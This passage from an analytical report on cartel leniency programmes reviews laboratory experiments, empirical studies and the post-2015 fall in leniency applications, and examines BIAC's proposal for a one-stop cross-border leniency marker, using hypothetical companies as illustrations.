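| No talking | – | 47% |
| Talking | 47% | 60% |
| Fines | 27% | 50% |
| Leniency | 13% | 16% |

Fines alone nearly halved the number of cartels but did not significantly lower prices. Adding leniency halved the number again, and prices fell too. Under leniency, members undercut the agreed price in 97% of cartels, compared with about three-quarters under the other rules, and no cartel lasted longer than one period.

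The students used leniency less than theory predicts. At least one member reported in 78% of the cartels, but only about half of the students who had successfully undercut the others reported. A student who won the market at 109 faced a fine of 10.9 points if the cartel came to light, and could have avoided it by paying one point to report.

The fall in cartels also depended on a rule of the game that a cartel could form only if every member agreed to talk, whereas real companies can go ahead without a reluctant rival. About as many students wanted to talk under leniency as under fines, but under leniency it was more common for a single member to block the cartel by refusing.

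### Pairs in Stockholm and Rome

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which 390 students played in pairs. Two students who competed earned 100 points each per period, and two who kept to the best joint price earned 180 each. A student who undercut that price could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20. After each period there was a 15% chance that everyone would get a new partner.

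Where cartels were illegal, a pair that had discussed prices faced a 10% risk of detection in each period, and each member was fined 200 if the cartel was detected. A member could also report the cartel, either secretly, before the partner saw the new price, or openly afterwards. Hinloopen and Soetevent had allowed only the later report. The secret report matters because a real company can cut its price and call the authority on the same day.

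Under leniency, a member who reported alone paid no fine, and if both reported at once, each paid half. Under a fourth set of rules, a member who reported alone also received the partner's fine as a reward.

| | No law | Fines | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a pair without a cartel formed one | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Periods in which a pair was in a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
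| Chance that a member reported an existing cartel | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Cartels in which a given member undercut the price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price in cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Average price overall (competitive price 3) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Leniency again reduced the number of cartels much more than fines alone did. The average price under leniency was also lower than under fines alone, but not significantly lower than with no antitrust law, because the surviving cartels charged more.

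Bigoni and colleagues attribute the high cartel prices under fines, unlike those under leniency, to students using the authority to punish cheats. When only the partner had undercut, 29% reported the cartel openly, although they also lost 200 points by doing so. In Rome, cartel prices averaged 3.6 in a version of the game without the option to report and 5.0 with it. In another version, students never met the same partner twice and so could gain nothing by punishing anyone, but they punished at least as often. They seem to have acted more from anger than calculation. Bigoni and colleagues doubt that this kind of punishment matters much for real cartels, where a report can bring other penalties, such as a ban on managers.

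Under leniency, 70% of the students who undercut also reported secretly, which destroyed trust. Close to 40% of convicted pairs under fines formed a new cartel immediately, but pairs almost never did so after a secret report. Students who undercut after a spell of cooperation later earned 119 points a period under leniency, against 160 under fines. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that students learned this and became reluctant to undercut.

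Part of the price difference comes from which prices count as cartel prices. A reported cartel legally ends, so the price war that follows doesn't lower the average cartel price. The law also deterred some students who would have made an agreement only to break it. Bigoni and colleagues find that this selection explains part of the rise in cartel prices, but not most of it.

Both experiments found that leniency reduces the number of cartels, but they differ on whether it lowers prices compared with no enforcement. One probable reason is that groups in Amsterdam stayed together for the whole session, so an early betrayal could damage cooperation in every later period, while students in Stockholm and Rome could start again with someone new. Real companies usually face the same rivals for years, as in Amsterdam, but they can report before their rivals notice a price cut, as in Stockholm and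 Rome. Neither experiment reproduces the stakes real companies face. Students in Amsterdam took home €14.40 on average, and nobody in either experiment risked prison or a lawsuit.

### Rewards and ringleaders in the laboratory

In Chen and Rey's model, very generous rewards backfire because cartel members can collude, confess and share the proceeds. The students could have done this by taking turns to report, which would have cancelled their expected fines, but no pair did. They formed 120 cartels under the reward rules, and a member reported 118 of them in the first period. Most students apparently formed a cartel to trick their partner into setting a high price and collect the reward. Rewards were the only policy that brought average prices significantly below their level with no law.

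This was an easy test for rewards because the students could exchange only proposed prices, so they could not arrange whose turn it was to report. Bigoni and colleagues accept that freer conversation might change the result, and real managers can discuss anything they like. Still, their result suggests that a reward scheme could work well for some time before cartels learned to exploit it.

Bigoni and colleagues also tested the American rule that denies leniency to a cartel's leader. It did not reduce the number of cartels further, and prices rose. But the cartels had only two members, so excluding the leader left one who could report, with no rival to race. The rule might work better in a larger cartel.

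### Working back from the cartels that authorities caught

Studies of real cartels start from the ones that authorities discovered. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) modeled how the number of discovered cartels relates to the number that exist. Miller applied the model to 20 years of American indictments and similar charges, a period that includes the 1993 revision of the leniency policy.

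An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose that each year 20 cartels form and the authority discovers a fifth of all existing cartels. The number of cartels settles at 100, and the authority finds 20 a year. The table shows how many it would find after a new leniency policy, depending on what the policy did.

| Effect of the policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
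| Detection doubles to 40%, and 20 still form each year | 40 | 32 | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| Detection doubles, and only 10 form each year | 40 | 28 | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| Detection stays at 20%, and 30 form each year | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 30 |

If leniency improves both detection and deterrence, the number of cartels discovered jumps and then falls below its old level. A steady rise means the policy has encouraged cartels, even though an authority might present the rise as a success.

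Miller found the American record consistent with better detection and deterrence. The method assumes that nothing else changed the number of cartels at the same time, but fines rose in the mid-1990s, soon after the revision of the leniency program. Bigoni and colleagues add that fewer cartels need not mean lower prices, since the surviving cartels in their experiment charged more.

Harrington and Chang (2009) proposed another test, based on how long discovered cartels had lasted. If a new policy is effective, the weakest cartels should collapse immediately, so those discovered soon afterwards should be sturdier and have lasted longer. Brenner's *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009) examined European Commission cases from 1990 to 2003 and found no such increase in duration. Bigoni and colleagues summarise this result as no significant gain in deterrence from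 the Commission's 1996 programme.

The European result does not contradict the American one. Hammond thought the Commission's 1996 programme was too unpredictable, and Brenner's data end a year after the Commission replaced it. Brenner's finding is therefore almost no evidence about the rules now in force.

Evidence from European Commission cases also raises doubts about how often companies lose first place by only hours. *Delays in Leniency Application*, by Jun Zhou and Dennis Gärtner, examined 16 years of the Commission's decisions and found that companies often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed, according to the abstract reproduced by Sokol. A confession that late gives the authority a conviction but does not end any overcharge, though the prospect of such confessions may still discourage new cartels.

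### Profit margins as a trace of hidden cartels

A cartel raises its members' profits even if nobody discovers it, so if leniency breaks up cartels or stops them from forming, profits should fall, including at companies that no authority ever investigated. Dong, Massa and Žaldokas (2019), in *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers*, applied this idea to companies in 63 countries and territories between 1990 and 2012. They measured each company's gross margin, the share of sales revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold.

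Countries adopted leniency in different years, so Dong and colleagues could use a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in margins in countries that had just passed a law with the change over the same years in countries that had not. If margins fell by five points in one country after its law and by two points elsewhere, the estimated effect of the law is a three-point fall.

The comparison would be misleading if countries adopted leniency because their margins were already about to fall. *Busted! Now What?* (Dong, Massa and Žaldokas, 2014), an earlier draft, argues that much of the pressure to adopt leniency laws came from outside. The United States pressed for stronger competition law in trade negotiations, and the EU promoted leniency among its members and trading partners. The draft also estimated that a leniency law raised the number of cartels convicted in a country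 by 154%. This effect disappeared when the researchers tested the laws as if each had passed three years earlier, so convictions do not seem to have been rising already.

The 2019 article found that leniency laws reduced gross margins. The 2014 draft estimated the drop at 6 percentage points, or 23% of the average margin of 26%.

The draft's figure looks large. For the average margin to fall from 26% to 20%, prices have to fall by about 7.5% if costs stay the same. The median cartel in the draft's data overcharged by 18.8%, so ending it would lower its prices by about 16%. Cartels that leniency ended or prevented would therefore have to account for nearly half of all sales. Cartels are probably not that common, so some of the drop in margins may have come from other changes in the same years, such as higher fines or better-funded authorities. The draft tested one rival explanation for the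 rise in convictions, which was the introduction of competition law itself, and found that leniency had a separate effect.

Dong and colleagues found that companies merged more after leniency laws passed, and that these mergers harmed firms further down the supply chain. Rivals that can no longer safely agree on prices can merge instead, so an authority that strengthens leniency may also need to review mergers more strictly.

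*Ratting out the cartel*, a 2025 conference paper by Nguyen, Fang and Wongchoti, extends the period to 2020 and covers 64 countries. It uses a newer statistical method because the usual one can give wrong results when countries adopt laws in different years. The usual method partly compares late adopters with early ones, whose margins may still be falling because of their own laws, which would make the late adopters' drop look smaller than it is. The paper looks at credit instead of margins, and finds that companies gave their customers longer to pay after a leniency law. Nguyen and colleagues read this as a sign of fiercer competition. That is plausible, but a fall in prices would be stronger evidence, since companies also extend credit for other reasons.

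### When one country's law reaches companies in another

A company based in a country without leniency may belong to a cartel that also operates in a country that has just adopted it, so a partner's confession there can expose the company at home. Some researchers have used this effect to study listed American companies between 1994 and 2012, assuming that leniency laws in the countries an industry trades with make collusion riskier for that industry. Their study is closer to the situation of Tarrow or Halden than the comparisons above are.

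These cross-border effects can bias comparisons between countries. If a leniency law in one country also lowers margins in a neighbouring country, using the neighbour as a control understates the law's effect. If cartels instead move their business to countries without leniency, margins there rise and the comparison overstates the effect. Hammond's account of cartels that stayed out of the United States shows that cartels can respond this way.

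Either way, an authority would not know whether companies would confess more readily if they had to be first in one queue instead of several. Authorities still keep separate queues, so researchers cannot compare confessions before and after a change to a single queue. An experiment could compare one queue with several, but the students in Amsterdam, Stockholm and Rome had only one authority to report to.

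A version with two could keep the pairs and profits of Bigoni and colleagues and have each pair sell in two countries. Each country would have its own authority, a 10% risk of detection and a fine of 100, so that the total fine stayed at 200. A student who reported in one country would have to wait 15 seconds before reporting in the other. In that time the partner could see that something had happened and report there first. Different groups would play under different rules:

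- **Separate and secret.** Each authority ranks reports by its own clock and tells the other nothing.
- **Separate and shared.** A report in one country leads to a conviction in both, but earns immunity only where the student filed it.
- **One queue.** A single report fixes the student's place in both countries.
- **One authority.** A single authority imposes the whole fine of 200, as a check that splitting the fine does not by itself change behaviour.

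The experiment should also vary the risk of detection, because Choi and Gerlach's predictions for the first two rules depend on it. Their model leaves out the fear that a partner will confess first. Giving each student a private hint about the strength of the authorities' case would show whether that fear is enough to make students confess when they might be first in only one queue.

The main result would be the number of cartels that form, since a single queue could produce more confessions by reducing the penalties for taking part. Students would also need to be able to talk freely, because cartel partners might agree in advance who will report where.

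## Counts of leniency applications since 2015 and the explanations for their fall

Between 2015 and 2021, the number of companies applying for leniency each year fell 58% in OECD countries and 65% across the 51 OECD and non-OECD jurisdictions for which Lapenta had complete figures. It fell 60% in Europe, 65% in Asia and the Pacific, and 66% in Latin America and the Caribbean. Of the jurisdictions that had received any applications, 82% received fewer in 2021 than in 2015.

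If companies confess less because they have to be first to file with too many authorities at once, adding more first-to-file systems would discourage confessions further. But there are several other explanations for the fall, and the number of applications is a crude measure.

### What the totals count

The totals mix first applicants with later ones, and a detailed confession that ends a cartel counts the same as one with little detail. The totals also depend heavily on a few authorities. Six OECD countries received more than 100 applications each over the seven years, while 70% received fewer than 50. One jurisdiction accounted for most of a jump in applications in Asia and the Pacific in 2018 and 2019.

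One cross-border cartel can also appear in the totals many times. Suppose companies confess in one year to ten local cartels, with one filing each, and to one worldwide cartel, with filings in twenty countries. Authorities record thirty applications. If companies confess the next year to ten local cartels and no worldwide one, authorities record ten. Applications fall by two-thirds, although the number of cartels reported falls only from eleven to ten.

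WilmerHale's *Disincentives to leniency* (2018) describes a considerable drop in immunity applications to the European Commission over two years, particularly for "global" cartels. But Sisco's *Is leniency declining for international cartels?* (2020) reports that enforcers from seven jurisdictions, including the EU, Japan and the United States, disagreed at a February 2020 conference about whether applications in international cases were falling.

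### The fall and partial recovery up to 2024

The OECD's ten-year review of competition enforcement gives yearly changes up to 2024. The table chains these changes into an index, with 2015 as 100. The figures for applications and dawn raids exclude the United States.

| Year | Leniency applications | Dawn raids in cartel cases | Cartel settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2016 | 83 | 98 | 115 |
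| 2017 | 75 | 111 | 106 |
| 2018 | 78 | 113 | 91 |
| 2019 | 67 | 118 | 84 |
| 2020 | 36 | 42 | 56 |
| 2021 | 41 | 89 | 80 |
| 2022 | 50 | 83 | 69 |
| 2023 | 79 | 72 | 64 |
| 2024 | 63 | 71 | 52 |

Applications fell by a third before the pandemic and nearly halved in 2020. By 2023 they had more than doubled from that low, to 383, which OECD (2025) describes as the highest number since 2016. They fell by a fifth in 2024, to more than a third below their 2015 level.

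The European Commission reports a steadier recovery. In October 2024 a senior Commission official said its leniency applications had risen for the fourth year running, according to A&O Shearman. In January 2026 its director for cartels still called them "healthy" (Hirst (2026), in *No-poach, information exchange, non-price collusion are on EU cartel radar, Jaspers says*). Both series can be accurate, since the Commission is one authority among many. However, the Commission's applications rose from a very low point, so they may still be below their 2015 level after four annual increases.

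### Whom the surveys asked

Much of the evidence about companies' motives comes from three small surveys:

- **France, 2013–14.** The competition authority wrote to more than 100 of the largest companies in France and more than 120 competition lawyers. About 20% replied, which is roughly 45 people. Autorité de la concurrence's *Etude relative au programme de clémence français* (2014) gives the results.
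- **EU, December 2019 to March 2020.** The law firm Covington and the Brussels School of Competition asked about the decline in EU applications. They received 98 responses, from 37 enforcers, 45 private practitioners and 16 company lawyers, according to Covington's *Leniency survey drives further discussion on how to boost applications* (2020).
- **France, 2023–24.** The authority wrote to more than 140 lawyers, and 69 replied. It did not survey companies this time. Autorité de la concurrence's *3ème étude relative au programme de clémence* (2026) gives the results.

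Experts can misjudge the trend. Most respondents to an earlier survey, described in Covington's *Study reveals leniency applications have not dropped* (2018), had seen no decline over the previous five years, although the OECD's total number of applications had by then fallen by about a fifth in three years.

A deterrent that has always existed can explain a low number of applications but not a fall, so any explanation for the fall must include something that changed after about 2015.

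### Damages claims

A company with immunity is an easy first target for customers' damages claims because it seldom appeals, so the authority's decision becomes final against it sooner than against cartel members that do. This risk grew at about the time leniency applications fell, since the EU's Damages Directive of 2014 made claims easier and France wrote it into national law in 2017.

French opinion seems to have shifted too. In 2014 the companies all said that civil claims were not a real threat. In the latest survey nearly 93% of the lawyers said that claims could deter a company from applying, though only 13% called the risk a very important factor that could make their clients hesitate. Two lawyers reported claims against their clients of more than eight times the fine. But the later survey asked only lawyers, and some lawyers had already considered civil claims decisive in 2014.

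The application counts give weaker support to the idea that damages claims deter applicants. Lapenta examined nine EU countries that had recently introduced new rules on damages. Applications declined afterwards in most of them, but in some the decline had started earlier, and in others applications later rose. Applications also fell steeply in the United States, where customers have been able to sue for far longer (Competition Policy International, 2022). In France, applications have grown by an average of 45% a year since 2020, while lawyers reported more and more damages claims. Claims probably discourage some companies from applying, but they can't account for most of the fall.

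Many governments limit the damages a successful leniency applicant owes. In the United States it pays single instead of triple damages, and in the EU it normally pays only for the harm to its own direct and indirect customers. The British authority has proposed freeing the first applicant from damages altogether, which would leave victims dependent on the other cartel members being able to pay. The European Commission firmly opposes such an exemption, according to Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* (2026).

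### Cost and paperwork

Companies and lawyers in the 2014 French survey both ranked the burden of the procedure as the strongest deterrent to applying, with companies scoring it above 7 out of 10 and lawyers above 6. They put the cost of an application at between several thousand and several million euros. This cost did not deter companies that could get immunity, but those seeking only a reduced fine weighed it against the likely saving. One lawyer had a client that decided not to apply because it expected the fine to be smaller than the cost.

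In the 2019–20 survey, 17% of practitioners and 13% of regulators blamed the decline in immunity applications mainly on paperwork and the duty to cooperate. If these percentages refer to the 45 private practitioners and 37 enforcers, they represent about eight practitioners and five enforcers.

Lapenta argues that the burden has grown because cartels have become more complex and investigations more often involve several authorities. France provides a partial test of whether a lighter procedure helps. The board of its competition authority used to issue a formal opinion on each application before the investigation began, which could take months. Applications rose after a law of December 2020 abolished this step, but some recovery was likely anyway because 2020 was the worst year of the pandemic. LexBlog's *The French Competition Authority Publishes Its Third Study on the Leniency Procedure*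 (2026) attributes the rise to changes introduced in 2023, but applications were already rising by then. Most of the lawyers surveyed had not yet used the reformed procedure.

### Criminal penalties and settlements

The threat of prison gives managers a stronger reason both to confess and to stop their partners from confessing. Lapenta reports that Australia received fewer applications in the four years after it introduced prison sentences for cartel offences in 2009. In the United States, applications rose after the 1993 reform even though managers already risked prison. The Australian change came too early to explain a fall after 2015. Criminal law could still explain part of the fall if prosecutors elsewhere had become more active, but Lapenta finds no conclusive evidence about criminal law's effect on applications.

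Settlements might discourage applications because a company that expects a discount for settling can wait to see whether the authority finds the cartel and how strong its case is. Between 2017 and 2021, about 40% of cartel investigations in OECD countries ended in settlements. A review of Ecuador's competition policy found that firms had an incentive to wait because the authority would accept commitments after opening an investigation.

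Waiting for the settlement discount looks weak as a general explanation, because the number of settlements roughly halved between 2015 and 2024. The discount can also be small. In a recent European Commission case about recycling old vehicles, every company received 10% off for settling, according to A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* (2026). The first company to add significant evidence gets 30–50% off, so waiting for the settlement discount alone would make little sense in Brussels.

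### Weaker independent detection

Companies risk less by staying silent if authorities find few cartels on their own. Lapenta explains how a successful leniency programme can weaken itself in this way. The authority moves staff to the cases that confessions bring in and searches less for cartels itself. Companies then notice that cartels come to light mainly when a member confesses.

The European Commission came close to this position. According to Lapenta, *The decline and fall of the leniency programme in Europe* (Ysewyn and Kahmann, 2018) reviewed the Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017 and found that all but two of the investigations had started with an immunity applicant. The Commission has since rebuilt its own detection work, and about half of its cartel investigations now begin without an application, according to Freshfields' *European Commission Says Leniency Returns*.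 In March 2024 its top competition official, Olivier Guersent, said that immunity applications had "magically" risen after it did this (Vasant, 2024, *EU's Guersent says immunity applications 'magically' rise*).

Guersent was praising his own department's policy, and the rise began at the low point of the pandemic. Still, his explanation seems better than the Commission's other explanation, that its online portal and published guidance made applying easier. Freshfields doubts that these changes were enough, since a faster form hardly affects whether a company decides to confess.

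The worldwide figures are harder to interpret. In 2020, travel and contact restrictions stopped many inspections, and applications fell by 46%. That fits the theory that companies apply more when they fear detection, though the restrictions probably also made it harder for companies to investigate themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, however, dawn raids rose by 18% while applications fell by a third, and between 2021 and 2023 raids fell while applications nearly doubled. Raids are an imperfect measure of detection because many follow a leniency application. A company deciding whether to stay silent cares about the chance of being caught without one, and nobody publishes that figure.

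### Do more enforcers encourage confession or discourage it?

Ten more jurisdictions in the OECD's data adopted leniency during the decade, bringing the total to 61 out of 66. Some people think this should increase confessions, because each new enforcer adds a possible fine and makes silence riskier. Lapenta suggests that foreign enforcement particularly helps young authorities, which have not yet imposed enough fines to be a serious threat on their own.

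The French surveys seem to support this. In 2014, companies rated an application to another authority 7 out of 10 as a reason to apply in France, and lawyers rated it 8. Only the reduction in the fine scored higher. In the latest survey, an application to another authority scored nearly 8. The lawyers explained that once a company has decided to confess and gathered its evidence, another filing takes little extra work. But the question was about companies already applying somewhere, so the answers show that a first confession leads to others but do not show whether the number of authorities makes the first one more likely.

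The opposing argument is that each new authority adds another race that the company may lose and another set of lawyers to pay. The Canadian Bar Association's *Costs and risks of cooperation* says that costs for multinational cartel members rise with the number of programmes. A&O Shearman attributes much of the decline to damages claims and to liability in other jurisdictions. Freshfields calls the lack of a single filing a practical obstacle. These are judgments of lawyers who advise applicants and don't measure how many companies stayed silent for this reason.

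Each argument can be right, but for different companies. In the earlier illustration with five authorities, a company that could be first in four queues expected to pay 0.8 of one authority's fine by confessing and 1.0 by staying silent. Suppose a sixth authority opens with the same fine and the same chances of catching the company. The company now expects to pay 1.2 if it stays silent. If it expects to be first in the new queue, it would still pay 0.8 by confessing, so the advantage of confessing doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. If it expects to be second, it would pay 1.6 by confessing, so it stays silent.

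An authority that never finds cartels itself, and only follows up confessions made elsewhere, does not make staying silent any riskier, so in this calculation it can only discourage confession.

National totals can't show which effect is larger. For each reported cartel, researchers would need to know which countries it affected, which authorities each member applied to and when, and each applicant's place in the queue. They could then compare cartels confined to one country with cartels that crossed borders, before and after another country adopted leniency. After the change, companies should report more cross-border cartels relative to domestic ones if extra enforcers encourage confession, and fewer if extra enforcers discourage it. The first year or two would be most informative, because the new enforcers may later also reduce the number of cross-border cartels there are to report.

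Another useful figure would be the number of lawyers who ask anonymously whether immunity is available and then never apply, although some will have stopped because their clients found that they had done nothing wrong. Authorities hold much of this information and could publish it without naming anyone. The French authority already reports that in 58% of its leniency cases between 2014 and 2023, the company had also applied to the European Commission.

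### Fewer applications, or fewer cartels?

One possible explanation for the fall is that companies are forming fewer cartels, which would be good news. The OECD's review notes that the decade began with some of the largest fines ever imposed, including €2.93 billion on truck makers in Europe, and that these may have deterred others. In December 2025 the OECD's secretary-general also gave deterrence and the growing complexity of cases as possible reasons for the drop in antitrust cases (Ferrari and Crofts (2025), in *Global antitrust enforcement on the wane, OECD head says*). The studies that found lower profit margins after leniency laws also suggest that deterrence played a part.

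Lapenta considers this reading too optimistic. In the studies he cites, the estimated share of undetected cartels has barely moved for decades. Applications did fall by more than cartel decisions, as they might if enforcement were working well and fewer cartels remained to be reported. But decisions come years after applications, so they would fall later in any case. A&O Shearman's *Immunity and leniency pipeline continues general decline* reports 32 leniency cases decided in 2021 and 18 in 2022.

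The recovery is another reason to doubt that applications fell because there were fewer cartels. The number of cartels is unlikely to have more than halved in five years and then more than doubled in three. Companies may have put off confessing during the pandemic and then caught up, which would also fit the drop in 2024. But in that case many of the cartels reported in 2023 already existed in 2020, when applications were at their lowest.

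## Proposals for a one-stop marker and why none has been adopted

Because neither authority recognises the other's markers, Halden has immunity in Brussels but faces prosecution in Washington, while Norrin has first place in Washington but faces a fine in Brussels. A one-stop marker would let a company claim its place with many authorities through a single filing. John Taladay, an American antitrust lawyer, proposed one in 2012 in the American Bar Association's *Antitrust* magazine. In December 2014 the Business and Industry Advisory Committee (BIAC), which represents companies at the OECD, put his plan to antitrust officials, who have not adopted it.

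### How one filing would reach many authorities

Under the plan in BIAC's *Use of Markers in Leniency Programs* (2014), one or more authorities, such as the US Department of Justice or the European Commission, would act as a clearinghouse. A marker would work as follows:

1. The company's lawyer applies to the clearinghouse and names the countries where the company wants a marker.
2. The clearinghouse checks that the lawyer has supplied the required information. It then alerts the authorities in those countries and tells them the official date and time of the application.
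3. An authority that already has an application about the same conduct can refuse the marker for its own country. Its refusal has no effect elsewhere.
4. The company is first in line at the other authorities for a set period. Before the period ends, it must perfect the marker at each of them under that country's own rules.

The authorities would share only the place in the queue. Each would still decide whether to grant immunity and whether to bring a case.

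Authorities and companies could both choose whether to take part. In BIAC's example, twenty authorities have joined and a company picks twelve. The clearinghouse alerts only those twelve. The company can approach the other eight later, but a rival may approach them first.

The OECD also considered letting a company file with any participating authority. That would be more convenient, but two cartel members could file in different countries within minutes of each other, and the authorities would have to work out who filed first. A single clearinghouse would avoid most of this problem. In either version, only the first applicant could use the system, and later ones would apply country by country.

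BIAC expected the plan to prevent leaks as well as split queues. A company must now hire a local lawyer in each country before it files there. Small countries have few law firms with an international antitrust practice, and those firms often already advise other cartel members. Each firm needs the names of everyone in the cartel to check for conflicts of interest, so several firms may learn of the cartel before one can take the case. With a one-stop marker, the company would still need local lawyers to perfect its applications, but a leak at that stage could no longer make it lose first place.

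Small authorities would also hear about more cartels. BIAC cites an informal 2013 poll of 150 experienced cartel lawyers, none of whom had worked on a case with more than ten leniency applications, although more than 50 jurisdictions enforced cartel law at the time.

### How much information, and for how long

The participating authorities would have to agree on what a company must tell the clearinghouse. BIAC proposed using the European Commission's list, because it covers everything the United States asks for and nearly everything other authorities ask for.

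The case of the pump-seal maker Tarrow shows the drawback of such a long list. Tarrow was ready to file in Washington on Monday evening, but not in Brussels until Tuesday morning. If it had relied on a one-stop marker alone, Osmund would have taken first place in Washington at 10 p.m. on Monday, and Tarrow would have risked a fine of €120 million. Tarrow would have done better to file separately in Washington on Monday and use the one-stop marker for the other countries on Tuesday morning. If Brazil had joined the system, this would also have put Tarrow ahead of Osmund there and saved it €30 million.

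With a shorter list, Tarrow could have reserved its place in every queue on Monday evening. But any company could then block its rivals in dozens of countries based on one employee's memory.

The authorities would also have to agree on how long the company keeps its place in line. BIAC's *Roundtable on challenges and co-ordination of leniency programmes* (2018) repeated the clearinghouse plan and described its core as a shared "marker priority date". The date would hold for "a defined reasonable period" while the company secured and perfected markers in each country. Each authority would only need to treat an application made within that period as if it had arrived on the shared date.

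BIAC's members think less than 30 days is too short for an international cartel, though BIAC did not propose a number of days in either year. According to BIAC, an outside contractor may need several days to process each employee's files, so weeks can pass before lawyers can search a company's emails. Employees who fear prison often admit little until the lawyers show them those emails. Rushed applicants then make broad claims that can misdirect an investigation.

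A longer marker period keeps rivals waiting and gives the cartel more time to hear about the confession. The OECD suggested that the system could set common rules for extensions or let each authority decide. If each authority decided, a company might get more time in Japan but lose its place in Brazil, so the order of applicants could differ between countries despite the shared date.

### The patent model

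Inventors have a similar problem, since a patent granted in one country gives no protection in another. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which the World Intellectual Property Organization administers, an inventor can start with one application to any participating patent office instead of many national ones. This secures priority in every participating country. An inventor who decides to continue then files national applications, and each country makes its own decision on the patent.

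Lapenta describes a 2022 OECD paper that proposed a one-stop marker. A cartel member would file with one body or designated authority, which would notify all affected jurisdictions. The patent system shows that countries can share a filing date while applying their own law to everything else.

The comparison with patents is weaker on secrecy. An inventor receives an exclusive right in return for publishing the invention, and publicity does little harm once the priority date is secure. It may even attract buyers and warn off imitators, so patent offices can tell the public about applications. But if news of a marker gets out before the inspections, the other cartel members can destroy evidence. Antitrust authorities would therefore have to keep a shared list of markers secret and still tell a new applicant whether first place was free. That answer alone can reveal that somebody has confessed,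 as it did to Osmund.

A patent application also does not admit guilt, so an inventor who fails to get a patent in Canada has no exclusive right there but owes no penalty for having applied. A company that applies for immunity in Canada and fails to get it has confessed to an authority that can fine it. Inventors therefore risk little by seeking priority everywhere, while a cartel member has good reason to choose where it applies. The 2014 plan allows this choice. If the clearinghouse had to notify every affected jurisdiction, as in Lapenta's summary of the 2022 model, a cautious company might not file at all.

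Inventors also know what they have invented when they file, but Halden knew only about hull coatings when it first went to Brussels. With a one-stop marker, Halden could have added tank linings everywhere with one update, and its mistakes in Poland and Greece would not have mattered. But if Norrin had reported the linings before that update, Halden could have lost first place for them in every country at once.

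### The objections and the replies

An authority may worry about losing control over immunity. BIAC replied that the system would require no sacrifice of sovereign authority, because each authority would still decide whether to grant immunity and whether to prosecute. That is true of the final decision, but an authority that joined could no longer give first place to a company that called it directly an hour after the alert arrived, even if that company had the best evidence about its market.

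Split queues can give authorities two willing witnesses. Norrin now has immunity to protect in Washington, and Halden has immunity to protect in Brussels. If Halden had named the United States in a one-stop application on the Friday, Norrin would have been second in both places and would have had less reason to help. BIAC described some companies that benefit from split queues as "undeserving conspirators who game the system". That fits Osmund, which filed in Brazil only because it had learned that somebody had confessed, but not Norrin, which applied without knowing about Halden.

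Some authorities may want to keep the right to refuse a marker, and BIAC would let them. Even if each of twelve authorities refused only one application in twenty, independently of the others, a company would get all twelve markers only 54% of the time.

A one-stop marker would also leave differences in the law. American policy excludes the leader of a cartel and requires prompt reporting, and the Commission has neither rule, so a company could be first in line with both and perfect its marker only in Brussels. Authorities could also disagree about whether two applications concerned the same cartel, a question that DHL and the Italian authority disputed over road transport. The OECD listed disputes among the system's drawbacks but did not say who would settle them.

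Confidentiality was the OECD's most serious practical concern, since a breach at one authority could compromise every investigation. Authorities may refuse to join a system with others that can't keep a secret or won't coordinate their searches. The OECD replied that companies already take this risk when they approach each authority separately, and that the system could start with a small group of authorities that trust one another and add members later.

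The second reply is more useful, but a small group would cover fewer fines. In the earlier illustration, Tarrow needed guaranteed first place in queues covering more than 75% of its possible fines before confessing cost less than staying silent. The United States and the Commission account for €210 million of its €300 million in possible fines, or 70%. Adding Japan raises the share to 77%. BIAC thought the system could not work without the American and European authorities and at least several others.

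A one-stop marker cannot help a company in countries that have no leniency programme, because they have no queue to join. The OECD's 2014 discussion of the plan did not cover these countries, though BIAC later listed the risk of triggering an investigation in one of them among the reasons companies hesitate to confess. Under the 2014 plan, the clearinghouse would not alert an authority that had not joined, but inspections in other countries might, and the company would have no protection from that authority.

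Somebody would also have to run the clearinghouse. An existing antitrust authority has the staff and secure systems, but it also prosecutes. If the US Justice Department ran the clearinghouse, a company that wanted markers only in Asia would have to send it the details and could hardly expect it to ignore the company's American sales. A separate body, like the one for patents, would not prosecute, but governments would have to create it and pay for it. An AI treaty might already have a body, set up for other purposes, that could run the clearinghouse.

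| Obstacle | Law or will? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a date set by another authority | Will in most jurisdictions, because the OECD found that authorities could usually change marker procedures without legislation. Law in the EU, where the ECN+ Directive ranks summary applications by the date the national authority receives them | Marker guidance, and EU legislation |
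| One list of information and one period | Mostly will | An agreement among the authorities |
| Who qualifies for immunity | Law or settled national policy | Nothing, if the authorities share only the date |
| Sending the alert abroad | Will, if the company consents when it applies | A secure channel and a standard consent form |
| Keeping the alert secret from local courts and prosecutors | Law | National disclosure rules |
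| Countries without leniency | Law or national policy | A national programme |
| Running the clearinghouse | Will and money | A host, a budget and a way to settle disputes |

### Who would gain

The law therefore does not explain why countries such as the United States, Canada and Japan have not tried a small version. One reason is probably that the authorities the system most needs would gain the least from it. The OECD expected the largest benefits to go to authorities whose leniency programmes had disappointed, often because the programmes were new or served small economies. These authorities would hear early about cartels that companies now report only in larger countries. Washington and Brussels already receive those reports and would do most of the clearinghouse work.

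They could still gain if the system brought in companies that now stay silent everywhere, but the OECD found too little evidence to say whether many such companies exist. It offered a rough calculation instead. If cartels cause billions of dollars of harm a year, finding one more average cartel for every hundred would save tens of millions, more than a medium-sized authority spends in a year. The system would therefore not have to achieve much to pay for itself, but the calculation gives no reason to think that it would find the extra cartel.

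Companies may also be less enthusiastic than BIAC, because a one-stop marker would protect their place in line without saving them much work. A company with twelve markers would still have to perfect twelve applications or withdraw some of them. The EU's summary applications save work but don't secure the company's place in every queue.

### One filing for the whole EU

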